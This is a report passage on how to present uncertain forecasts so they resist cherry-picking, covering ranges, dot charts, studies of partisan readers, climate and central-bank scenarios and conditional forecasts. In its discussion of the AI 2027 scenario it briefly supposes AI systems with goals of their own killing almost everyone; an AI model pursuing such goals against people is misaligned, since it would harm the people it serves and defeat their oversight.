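Supporters can no longer assume that almost all the likely costs are near $1.1 billion, nor can opponents assume that they are near $2.4 billion. Neither side can treat its figure as a limit, because the last sentence gives a 10% chance of a cost below the lower figure and a 10% chance of one above the higher. Anyone who dismisses the wide range as a sign of ignorance also has to account for the narrower range beside it.

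Both ranges should come from the same forecast. If the forecaster published one range from an optimistic model and another from a pessimistic one, readers could choose between them, as they could between Kuhn's opposing sources. They might also underestimate the uncertainty. *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty on the Processing of Climate Models Projections* reports that when experts gave ranges and also disagreed with each other, people's median estimate of the overall range was about a third too narrow.

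The new version still has weaknesses. An opponent can say that the cost has a 10% chance of exceeding $2.4 billion, which is true but draws attention to an unlikely outcome. A supporter can quote "between $1.4 billion and $1.9 billion" without mentioning that the cost is as likely to fall outside that range as inside it. And if the hearing is focused on the $2 billion budget, even the last row of the table only narrows the chance of exceeding it to a 15-point range. The forecaster should then answer the question directly: "If the city builds the terminal, there is about a 20% chance that it will cost more than the $2 billion budget."

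## Charts of uncertain forecasts

Unlike a range alone, a chart can show which values are more likely, but it also gives people new things to single out, such as a peak, an edge or one unusual line. Charts made of dots that readers can count seem to leave the least room for interpretation. However, most of the evidence comes from people who had no reason to want a particular answer, and the few studies of people who did are less encouraging.

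### What each chart shows

All the common charts start from a distribution, which gives the probability of every possible value, and turn it into marks on a page.

| Chart | How it shows the distribution | What someone can pick from it |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bar | A bar covers the middle part of the distribution, often 80% or 95% | Either end |
| Fan chart | Shaded bands around a central line widen as the forecast looks further ahead | The central line alone, or the edge of the outer band |
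| Hurricane cone | A widening outline encloses the likely path of the storm's center | A town just outside the outline, as if it were safe |
| Density curve | The curve is higher where values are more likely, and the area under part of it gives a probability | The peak, or a long tail |
| Quantile dotplot | Each dot stands for an equal share of the probability, such as 5% | The tallest stack, or one distant dot |
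| Animated hypothetical outcomes | Each frame shows one possible outcome | A screenshot of one frame |
| Set of model runs | Each run gets its own line or dot | The highest or lowest run |

The edges of bars, bands and cones can mislead readers because they look like limits. *Striking a Balance* (2024), a study of charts that combine several forecasts, notes that readers often treat values inside such summaries as possible and values outside them as impossible. Drawing separate storm tracks instead of a cone doesn't fully solve this, since people may then judge a town's risk by whether a track happens to cross it.

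Fan charts, which the Bank of England has moved away from, at least show that uncertainty grows with time. This matters for election polls, which measure opinion today but are often read as forecasts of the result. *Mundus vult decipi, ergo decipiatur* (Bauer, Klima and colleagues, 2021) discusses ways to show the difference between a poll and a forecast, and suggests charting the probabilities of events instead of each party's share of the vote. Readers who want to know whether a coalition will win a majority then don't have to work it out from several overlapping ranges.

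### The port in 20 dots

To draw a quantile dotplot, a forecaster divides the distribution into slices of equal probability and puts a dot in the middle of each. With 20 dots, the first goes at the date by which the port has a 2.5% chance of opening, the second at the date for 7.5%, and so on. The port has a 35% chance of opening by the end of 2030, so seven dots fall before that deadline and the eighth, at 37.5%, falls after it.

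The chart can also show the funding vote. Since the vote is a coin flip, the forecaster can draw ten filled dots for the case in which funding passes and ten hollow ones for the case in which it fails. The result might look like this:

| Opening year | Dots |
|---|---|
| 2029 | ●● |
| 2030 | ●●●●○ |
| 2031 | ●●●○ |
| 2032 | ●○○ |
| 2033 | ○○ |
| Later or never | ○○○○ |

Each of the chart's 20 dots represents 5%. Two dots fall in 2029 and five in 2030, which gives a 35% chance before the deadline. Six of the ten filled dots come before the deadline, which gives the 60% forecast, and one of the ten hollow dots does, which gives the 10% forecast. A supporter who wants to show only the 60% has to erase the hollow dots, which are half the chart, and a website with guardrails would keep them visible.

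Like rounding, the dots can hide a small risk. An outcome with a chance below 2.5% may not get a dot, so it needs its own sentence.

The dots also need a label. In *Swaying the Public*, Yang, Cai and colleagues interviewed 13 people about possible election charts, and 12 mistook marks such as dots for real things like votes, districts or polls. The researchers then added text beside their charts to explain that each dot meant one election outcome. For the port, the label could read "Each dot is one of 20 equally likely outcomes."

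### Which charts people read accurately

*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) compared four chart formats in a game about an imaginary sports team. The 622 participants saw two distributions of the team's score, one with a new player and one without. They estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the player, then decided whether to pay for the player. Each participant saw only one format, and half the time the charts included a line marking the average of each distribution.

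| Format, without the average marked | Average error in the estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Quantile dotplot with 20 dots | 8.6 points |
| Density curve | 12.4 points |
| Animated outcomes | 14.0 points |
| 95% interval | 14.8 points |

People underestimated the player's effect with every format. They did surprisingly badly with the animation, even though they only had to notice how often one mark landed to the right of the other.

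Of the 442 participants who gave a usable description of their method, 62% mentioned the distance between the two distributions but not how spread out they were, so many seem to have relied on distance alone. The same distance can correspond to very different probabilities, depending on the spread. On the charts in this experiment, a 95% chance of scoring more with the player looked like a gap of about 8 points when the distributions were narrow and 25 points when they were wide. Someone who wants to make a difference look small can exploit readers' reliance on distance by extending the axis range.

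Adding a line to mark the average hardly affected people's estimates in a study by Kale and colleagues, who had expected it to make people ignore the uncertainty. The line increased the error by 0.8 points with narrow distributions, but with wide ones it reduced the error by 1.5 points for intervals and 1.0 for density curves. Marking the median on a forecast chart therefore probably does little harm to people's understanding of the probabilities.

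Decisions were a different matter. The team had a 50% chance of winning an award worth $3.17 million, and the player cost $1 million. Buying the player made sense if the new chance of winning, p, satisfied

3.17p − 1 > 3.17 × 0.5,

or p > 0.815. With wide distributions, people bought the player too readily whatever the format. Density curves and intervals without the average led to the least biased decisions in that case, although intervals had produced the worst probability estimates. Marking the average moved the point at which people were willing to buy about 2 percentage points further from the best one. Many individuals also estimated badly but decided well.

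In *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making*, Oral, Dragicevic and colleagues (2023) tested the difference directly by asking 601 people to make either a judgment or an equivalent decision. Their first experiment was inconclusive. In the second, decisions were more accurate than judgments, the opposite of what they had expected. The differences were small, but they are a reason to measure both, because a chart that helps a council read the port's chances correctly won't necessarily help it vote well.

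A designer with many forecasts to show also has to choose which ones to draw. *Striking a Balance* tested eight designs in two experiments, with 695 and 389 people, using sets of 24 to 44 real forecasts of deaths from a disease. People predicted the outcome best, and were least surprised by it, when they saw eight lines, one from each cluster of similar forecasts. They put more trust in more condensed summaries.

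When a chart shows one line for each cluster of similar forecasts, readers can't judge probabilities by counting lines. Suppose 36 of 43 forecasts are close together and the other seven each form their own cluster. The chart then has eight lines, and only one of them represents the 36 forecasts that make up 84% of the total. An opponent of that majority view could truthfully say that most of the lines on the chart differ from it. An AI forecaster with five runs can show all five. If it has hundreds, it is safer to draw dots that each represent the same share of the overall probability.

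### Partisans and election forecasts

Most chart studies measure how accurately neutral readers understand a chart or how much they trust it, and few vary what the readers want to be true. In one experiment, the sports team was imaginary, so participants had no existing loyalty to it. *Striking a Balance* called COVID-19 "a type of disease" so that people's experiences of the pandemic wouldn't affect their answers. This approach is sensible for testing whether a chart is readable, but it leaves out the pressure a forecast faces at a public hearing from people who want it to support their side.

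Elections let researchers test forecast charts on people who care about the outcome. For the 2022 US midterms, Yang and Cai's team built a website with its own forecasts for governors' races and followed 1,327 people in 15 states. Participants saw one dotplot for the race, a separate dotplot for each candidate, a shaded interval for each candidate, or an animation of balls falling through pegs, as in Plinko.

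The Georgia forecast gave the Republican, Brian Kemp, a 73% chance of beating the Democrat, Stacey Abrams. The single dotplot showed Kemp winning in 73 of 100 dots. The interval chart gave Kemp 46.3% to 57% of the vote and Abrams 43% to 53.7%, so a hopeful Democrat could correctly quote 53.7%.

The forecasts heightened people's emotions, increased their trust in forecasts and slightly affected their intentions to take part in the election. The intervals had the strongest effects overall, while the single dotplot raised trust the most after the election. Both created gaps in emotion and trust between supporters of different parties, especially when the forecast favored a Republican. Dotplots may therefore help people read a probability, but supporters of the two parties may still react to it differently. Yang and colleagues declined to recommend any of the four designs because a display that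 stirs emotions might affect how people vote.

Some of the same researchers later studied what happens when forecasts seem to fail (Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, *In Dice We Trust*, 2024). In three experiments with 498 people in total, participants went through ten simulated presidential elections and chose which forecasting website to use. In one experiment, eight forecasts were correct and two were not (Northwestern Engineering, *Building Informative and Trustworthy Election Forecasts*, 2024).

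Text summaries and dotplots kept the most trust, well ahead of intervals and the Plinko animation. This is encouraging for chatbots, which mostly answer in text. But trust also depended substantially on whether the forecast's favorite had won and on the reader's party. The win probabilities ranged from 5% to 95% in steps of ten percentage points, so if each came up once, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's favorites would lose 2.5 of the ten elections on average. Participants who lost trust after a miss may have been punishing the forecaster for a normal result.

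The researchers also tried adjusting the charts for people's tendency to treat a likely event as almost certain. For example, if people act on a 71% forecast as if it were 80%, the study's formula implies that a chart would have to show about 64% for them to act as if the chance were 71%. This adjustment had little or no effect on trust. An AI forecaster should avoid it anyway, because the chart would no longer show the model's forecast, and anyone who noticed could fairly call it misleading.

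Some publishers leave out the probability of winning. Jessica Hullman (2021), in *Forecast displays that emphasize uncertainty*, praised *The Economist* for a German election chart that showed ranges without single estimates or win probabilities. But in *Is there a middle ground in communicating uncertainty in election forecasts* (2020), Hullman had wondered whether readers who want a win probability would find a way to get one anyway. The experiment with the sports team suggests that readers who estimate it from intervals will often be far off, and each side can choose its own estimate. It seems better to publish the win probability with the chart.

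Publishers may also hide uncertainty to protect their reputations. *Showing uncertainty should build trust, but new research shows it makes people more likely to doubt data* (ASU News, 2026) describes research in which showing uncertainty sharply lowered people's ratings of how accurate the information was but barely changed how fair and honest it seemed. One of the researchers concluded that "there's no reward for including" uncertainty. That is true for someone who only wants to be trusted, but when the information really is uncertain, readers who rate it as less accurate have understood the chart.

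Explanatory notes on a chart can also reduce readers' trust. According to Georgia Tech, the researchers Cindy Xiong and Chase Stokes found that notes pointing out patterns in election data barely changed people's predictions but made them suspicious of the designer's views. The researchers recommend including both sides. On the port chart, a note about the two early dots in 2029 would need another about the four dots for "later or never".

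### Negotiators in Paris

The most direct test on people with real political stakes took place at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris. For *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) interviewed 217 people representing more than 100 countries. They describe more than half as negotiators, including eight heads of delegations, although their supplement lists 104 negotiators, slightly less than half.

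The researchers first asked how much the world would warm by 2100 if every country kept its climate pledges. Participants gave a probability for each of four ranges: less than 2 °C, 2–3 °C, 3–4 °C and more than 4 °C. The median probability for less than 2 °C was 8%. The conference where they answered later set a goal of "well below 2 °C". Only 18% of participants gave probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled the rest.

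Participants then saw a scenario in which global emissions stayed roughly constant throughout the century, and the warming that 30 climate models projected for it. Everyone saw a box covering the middle 90% of the projections, with a line at the average. One group saw only the box, another also saw a dot for each model outside it, and a third saw the box with a dot for every model. Participants then gave new probabilities for the four ranges, assuming this scenario.

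About 19% of participants adopted the models' distribution almost exactly, 61% moved toward it and 18% didn't change their answers. Bosetti and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of probabilities by squaring the difference for each range, adding the four squares and taking the square root. The average distance from the models' distribution fell from 0.41 to 0.32, so participants closed only about a fifth of the gap. Their new answers were closer to their first estimates (a distance of 0.21) than to the models' distribution.

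Showing every model seemed to help. It made people about 16 percentage points more likely to move closer to the models' probability for a given range than showing the box alone did. Showing only the models outside the box made no difference. The three groups found the information about equally credible, so the dots don't seem to have worked by making it more credible.

The evidence for this benefit is weaker than it first appears. The effect was 12 or 13 points without the rescaling, and it was not statistically significant on other measures, such as the overall distance. The supplement includes this qualification, but the abstract simply calls the format with every model "more effective", so people who read only the abstract will probably be too confident in the format.

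The team repeated the experiment with 113 business students (the paper's main text says 140) playing countries in a mock negotiation. The students started with estimates similar to those of the conference participants in Paris but moved closer to the models, and 25% adopted the models' distribution almost exactly. The format made no difference to the students. Among the Paris participants, negotiators were about 14 percentage points less likely than the others to move closer to the models for a given range, possibly because they were reluctant to depart from their countries' positions. But the students were also less confident than the Paris participants and 17 years younger, with an average age of 25, so stakes are not the only possible explanation for the difference between the two groups.

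A small change also doesn't prove that someone was stubborn. Only the second question fixed emissions after 2030, so the two answers could reasonably differ for reasons unrelated to the models. An expert might also think that 30 models don't cover all the uncertainty. A draft of the paper described adopting the models' forecast as most people's "rational" response. The journal version acknowledges that participants who knew about controversies over the forecast could reasonably give more weight to their own views.

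The researchers didn't test whether a format brought opposing sides together, which is the main limitation for this report's question. Before seeing the models, representatives of emerging economies estimated the probability of warming above 4 °C to be about 10 percentage points higher than others did. If the dots shifted everyone's estimates by the same amount in the same direction, that difference would remain.

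### What people see when they already have a view

Beliefs can affect even simple readings of a chart. Xiong, Stokes and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing What You Believe or Believing What You See*, asked people to estimate correlations from scatterplots, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Participants first saw the plots with the axes labeled "X" and "Y", then saw the same dots with labels such as "environmental regulations" and "air quality". They overestimated the correlation by about 0.1 when they believed the two things were related, and underestimated it by about the same amount when they believed they were unrelated. Two readers with opposite beliefs could look at a correlation of 0.6 and report 0.7 and 0.5.

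Xiong and colleagues point out that people may have seen the dots differently, paid attention to different dots or just chosen a different number. They also cite a study in which liberals looking at a chart of global temperatures focused more on the rise, and conservatives more on how flat the line was.

Ambiguous charts make cherry-picking easier. *Contextualization or Rationalization* (Wang, Borland and colleagues, 2026) used nine scatterplots in which five of ten pilot viewers had seen mainly a trend and the other five mainly clusters. In the study, people who expected one variable to cause the other were more likely to see a trend. When a pattern contradicted their expectations, they often explained it away by suggesting that data were missing or that something else was responsible. A clearer chart can limit disagreement about the pattern, but even when it plainly shows seven dots out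 of 20, people can still explain them away.

An experiment with American partisans gives some support for showing individual points. Markant, Sah and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance*, asked 483 Democrats and Republicans to predict how strongly the other party supported political violence and undemocratic practices. Most groups then saw the real average from a survey, either alone, with a bar covering the middle 75% of answers, or with a dot for every answer. People who saw all the dots remembered the answers most accurately. Both they and the people who saw only the average expressed less support of their own for such acts than a control group did. The bar again did worst, with a weaker effect on support. The charts showed survey results rather than forecasts, but their readers did favor one side.

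Asking people to draw what they expect before they see the data may also help. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which some participants tilted a line to show the relationship they expected and used a slider to show how unsure they were. They then saw a small, sometimes misleading sample of data. They drew 21% more correct conclusions and made 12% fewer false discoveries than people who had not stated their expectations. Extra marks highlighting evidence against their expectations gave no further benefit.

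But the researchers had based the true relationships on common beliefs, which they collected from 40 other people, so participants who relied more on what they already believed would tend to be right. A port supporter who draws an optimistic forecast first might also become more attached to it, a risk Koonchanok and colleagues mention.

Another option is to slow readers down. In *Mitigating Confirmation Bias through Hand-Drawing Videos* (Lin, Xiong and Zhang, 2026), 87 students saw either finished bar charts or videos of a hand drawing them. The videos doubled the odds of a correct answer on gun control and vaccination, but made no significant difference overall. The evidence that they worked better on gun control and vaccination than on neutral topics was weak (p = 0.084).

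An AI forecaster could ask a user to place 20 dots before it shows its own. A supporter who puts 14 dots before the deadline, and then sees that the forecast puts seven there, can't easily claim to have expected the forecast. Whether the supporter would then move toward seven is much less certain. The people in Paris also gave their own probabilities first, and closed only a fifth of the gap.

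## Scenarios and conditional forecasts

A scenario describes one course of events, such as the council funding the port, the builders finishing early and the first ship docking in 2029. Unlike a dot chart, it can show how an outcome might come about. But people tend to think a detailed story is likelier than it is, and anyone who retells it can leave out the condition it depends on. Scenarios seem safest when the forecaster gives a probability for the whole group of futures each one represents, and conditional forecasts seem safest when the forecaster shows every branch and how likely it is.

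### How detail makes a story seem likelier

Suppose the port has won its funding, and a story takes it through five more steps. The permits arrive, a contractor signs, the dredging ends on schedule, the cranes come on time and a ship docks in 2029. Each step has an 80% chance if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33.

Each step is likely, but the whole story probably won't come true. The funded port still has a 60% chance of opening by the end of 2030, because it could also open in ways the story leaves out, such as after a delay with the cranes. Showing that the story is unlikely therefore doesn't show that the port will be late.

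In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how easily people judge a specific scenario to be more likely than a broader one that includes it, a mistake known as the conjunction effect. In their best-known problem, they described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

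Critics objected that the students might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the first option to a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still made the mistake.

In another of their experiments, 115 professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting conference made real forecasts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations that year. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Each analyst saw only one version, so nobody could have reinterpreted it in light of the other. The analysts asked only about the suspension may not have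 thought of a good reason for it, and the invasion supplied one.

Just imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. In a 1978 study by John Carroll, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the next day's presidential election thought a Carter win more likely than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. Steven Sherman and colleagues found in 1985 that the effect depends on how easy the outcome is to imagine. People who imagined having a disease with familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. A vivid story about the port could therefore change readers' estimates even if it contained no new evidence.

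Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that explaining a second plausible outcome weakened the effect of explaining the first. But considering more scenarios can also lead people to overestimate the probability of every one. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock described experts who worked through many detailed scenarios and then gave them probabilities that added up to well over 100%. Writing a Yes story and a No story, as Metaculus's bots do, is useful only if the forecaster then makes the probabilities add up to 100%.

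The opposite mistake is to make an outcome look unlikely by listing everything that has to go right. In the Astral Codex Ten post, one of the systems that Scott Alexander asked about colds justified its 7% forecast by citing a "tough conjunctive chain of requirements". A treatment had to work against hundreds of viruses, reach the market in time and win over the public, and its effect had to be measurable. Four steps of 51% each would give 7%, but the explanation included no probabilities for the steps. Someone who wanted a lower number could keep splitting the steps, since ten steps of 70% each give only 3%.

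Multiplying is also wrong if the steps tend to succeed together and each percentage was estimated without assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. If five steps each have an 80% chance estimated this way, the chance that all five happen could be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

RCP8.5, the most disputed scenario in climate research, shows what happens when readers overlook the assumptions behind a conditional forecast. It is one of four pathways that climate modelers adopted around 2011. The 8.5 is the extra warming influence in 2100, in watts per square meter. Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who developed the pathway, assumed a large population, slow technological progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. Its emissions were near the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. Researchers chose which scenarios to write, so this rank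 is weak evidence of how likely such a future was.

Many later studies nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual". The scenario assumes that the world burns far more coal and adopts no climate policy, but the phrase implies that the world is heading there anyway.

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized this use of the pathway in *Nature* in 2020. They pointed out that it generally required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, more than some estimates of recoverable coal. They argued that existing policies would lead to warming of about 3 °C. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied the same year that the world's total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the pathway's, and that the pathway was also the best match up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were already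 falling below the pathway's.

Hausfather and Peters have the better case about 2100. The four pathways differed little up to 2020, so a good match until then can't show which one the world will follow through 2100. Schwalm's team has a stronger case for studies of the next few decades. An engineer can also use RCP8.5 to test whether a sea wall would survive an extreme future, as long as nobody presents that future as the expected outcome.

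In its 2021 report, the IPCC gave a best estimate of 4.4 °C of warming by late this century for the pathway's successor and 2.7 °C for an intermediate scenario. It generally assigned no likelihoods to its scenarios, although one chapter said the likelihood of the highest ones was considered low. A campaigner could therefore quote 4.4 °C accurately without mentioning that low likelihood, and readers would have to find that chapter to learn of it.

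Opponents of climate policy have also used the scenario. President Trump's May 2025 executive order cited federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science. The order's criticism of the scenario's coal assumptions was correct, but a bad choice of scenario in some studies doesn't discredit the many findings that don't depend on it.

Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues have designed new scenarios for the next round of climate model experiments, which will inform the IPCC's seventh assessment. Their highest scenario has lower emissions than RCP8.5's successor, whose emissions they no longer consider plausible given cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. People can still cherry-pick from this change, with one side saying that scientists have dropped their scary scenario and the other that climate policy is working.

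### A story with a year in its title

Forecasts about AI have produced a similar dispute. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems learn to automate coding in early 2027 and far surpass people at every cognitive task by the end of that year. In one ending, companies keep racing, and AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down and the outcome is much better. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario a best guess and "one of many possible futures" in the introduction.

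The forecaster Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be with that much detail. He also said that a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, which is a good reason to write one but also for readers to be careful. The team added the second ending partly because it feared that having only one would make the team look too confident.

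The writers themselves thought some of the details were unlikely. Lifland recalled giving the AI's particular goals perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. Many on the team put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at close to 50%, and Lifland put it lower. If we can multiply these estimates, the chance of both details being right is at most 5% to 10%, before counting the rest of the story.

A story built from the most likely event at each step also has too few surprises. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. Nothing extraordinary will probably happen in any given month, but over five years the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or 84%. The writers could add a surprise to make the story more typical, but critics could then point out that this particular surprise is improbable.

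The year in the title caused the most trouble. It was the team's mode, the single most likely year, and not its median, the date by which they thought the event had a 50% chance of happening. Suppose a forecaster gives artificial general intelligence a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 22% in 2027, 18% in 2028, 14% in 2029 and less in each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is in 2029 because that is when the cumulative probability passes 50%. Someone who compares the mode with the median can report a two-year delay when the forecast hasn't changed.

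In January 2026, the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the *Guardian* and others had compared the team's old mode with medians from its new model. Some articles also attributed figures based on Lifland's settings to the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. The *Guardian*'s article, which also ran in the *Irish Examiner* as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The *Independent* gave its readers the correction by quoting his explanation that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published".

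The newspapers were right that the forecast had moved later, but some exaggerated by how much. Kokotajlo's median had gone from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. The team was partly to blame because, as AI Futures Project acknowledged, it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who had helped write the story, suggested thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that only about one future in five would move as fast or faster, but few people who heard the title would have heard this description.

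The forecasts then moved back. The table follows Kokotajlo's until November, when the team gave a joint one.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Likeliest year for AGI 2027, median 2028 |
| January 2026 | Median for AGI December 2030 |
| April 2026 | Median for an "automated coder" moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 |
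| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down |

People can also cherry-pick by choosing among different milestones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as an AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher would let a company do without human researchers too. The team uses "AGI" to mean an AI that beats top experts at virtually every task.

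In the November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds mainly because the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The rest of the update's title is "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

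That title omits the condition that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose "likely" means a 70% chance without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would delay the milestone beyond 2027. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. The omission matters especially because the same post urges companies and governments to slow down. If they do and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, critics could quote the title as a failed prediction, even though its condition was never met.

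A summary can drop the probability as well. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and that Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Near the end, Patel writes that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year".

### The Bank of England drops its central forecast

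Central banks publish scenarios to explain how they would respond if the economy took another course. For years the Bank of England published a single most likely path for inflation surrounded by a fan chart. After it failed to foresee the lasting rise in inflation that followed the pandemic, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting.

Bernanke's April 2024 report said that fan charts had "weak conceptual foundations" and received little public attention. According to MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis*, the report recommended eliminating them, and the Bank of England accepted all twelve of its recommendations. Bernanke also wanted the Bank to put less emphasis on its central forecast and regularly publish alternatives. In a passage quoted by City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform*, the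 report argued that scenarios would give the public more information about the reasons for policy and the risks to the forecast.

The Bank of England at first published scenarios alongside a central projection, as in its *Monetary Policy Report February 2026* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported that in April the Bank replaced its single forecast with three scenarios because of uncertainty caused by the Iran war. In Scenario A, the least inflationary, the energy shock is short, households cut their spending, and inflation peaks at a little over 3.5% before falling back below 2%. Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets interest rates, said in his speech *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026) that the April report contained nothing "that could be described as a central forecast".

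Central Banking's *BoE's scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members* reports that former members of the committee approve of the new approach and think it suits very uncertain times. When a war could end next week or spread, a single forecast path can hide what matters most. But because the Bank's report doesn't indicate which scenario is likelier, a borrower who hopes for lower interest rates can treat Scenario A as the Bank's forecast, and a union negotiating wages can choose a scenario with higher inflation, without contradicting the report.

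The press seems to prefer a single number when it can get one. In November, as the Bank raised its interest rate to 4%, the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, summed up the new outlook in a press release headlined *Bank pushes up inflation peak to 4.9 per cent*. Readers could not tell from the headline how likely that peak was or what it depended on.

Scenarios are also harder to check than central forecasts. Bernanke recommended that the Bank of England's staff highlight significant forecast errors and their sources, and the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) responds to that. Staff can compare a central forecast of 3% inflation with an outcome of 5%, but if the 3% came from a scenario, the forecasters can reply that its assumptions didn't come true. With three scenarios, there is also a fair chance that one will look right afterwards.

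### Whether to give scenarios probabilities

Climate researchers had this argument after the IPCC published a set of emission scenarios in 2000 and declined to say how likely each was. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist, objected in *Nature* that policymakers would then have to guess the probabilities themselves, and would do it worse than the experts. Two of the scenarios' developers, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, replied that future emissions depend on human choices, and that nobody can estimate probabilities for those as scientists do for physical processes.

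Katzav, Thompson and colleagues make a newer version of this case in *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections*. Their test is whether forecasters believe the probabilities they publish. In their example, a weather model runs five times and never produces rain on a certain afternoon ten days ahead. A forecast of 0% would be absurd, since models are unreliable that far ahead. Even with a perfect model, if the chance of rain were 20%, five independent runs would all miss it 33% of the time. Likewise, the share of an AI forecaster's stories that end with an open port isn't the probability that the port will open.

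Qualifiers about such models may not reach users. In its 2013 report, the IPCC judged that a range covering 90% of model runs was only "likely" to contain the real temperature change, which allows up to a one-in-three chance that the change falls outside it. Katzav and colleagues point out that researchers who study the effects of climate change often use only inputs from inside the range. Those researchers' results then look more certain than the IPCC's judgment allows.

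Katzav's group would rather describe what is possible. Possibility theory gives each outcome a value from 0 (the evidence rules it out) to 1 (nothing counts against it), and several rival outcomes can all get 1. This avoids false precision but doesn't prevent cherry-picking. If on-time and late openings of the port both get 1, each side can quote the one it prefers.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the American research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise planners to prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging rather than argue over precise probabilities. They compare this to how governments plan for a war over Taiwan even if they think one is unlikely. This approach makes sense for choosing which plans to write, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on each.

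Spending decisions need at least a rough probability. If a sea wall costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of damage in a high-emission future and none otherwise, it is worth building when that future has more than a 10% chance. A council that refuses to name a probability still has to decide whether to build the wall, and so acts as if the chance were above or below 10%. The council may only need to know whether the chance is above 10%, so "probably between 15% and 40%" would be enough.

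An AI forecaster should attach probabilities to its scenarios for questions that resolve within a year or two, because it can check its record on hundreds of them. Nobody has such a record for emissions in 2100, so there the forecaster can give a broad range, explain its basis, and identify any scenario it included as a stress test. If it says nothing about likelihood, readers will judge for themselves, and some will treat an extreme scenario as the expected outcome, as happened with the "business as usual" scenario.

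Forecasters should assign each probability to a group of futures, not to the story that illustrates the group. "There is a 65% chance that the port misses its deadline, and here is one way that could happen" is accurate. "There is a 65% chance that the vote fails in March and the contractor leaves in May" would give far too high a probability to one specific way of missing it. The groups should not overlap and should cover every possibility, so that their probabilities add up to 100%.

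### Branches that add up to the whole

A conditional forecast is a scenario reduced to one condition and one probability. If the conditions B₁, B₂ and so on don't overlap and cover every case, the law of total probability gives the overall chance of an event A:

P(A) = P(A | B₁) × P(B₁) + P(A | B₂) × P(B₂) + …

For the port, the weights are the even odds on the funding vote. The table breaks the 35% down.

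| | Opens on time | Late or never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding passes | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Funding fails | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Total | 35% | 65% | 100% |

A reader who knows the 60% and the 10% but not the weights can put the overall chance anywhere between them. A supporter who thinks the vote is bound to pass will choose 60%.

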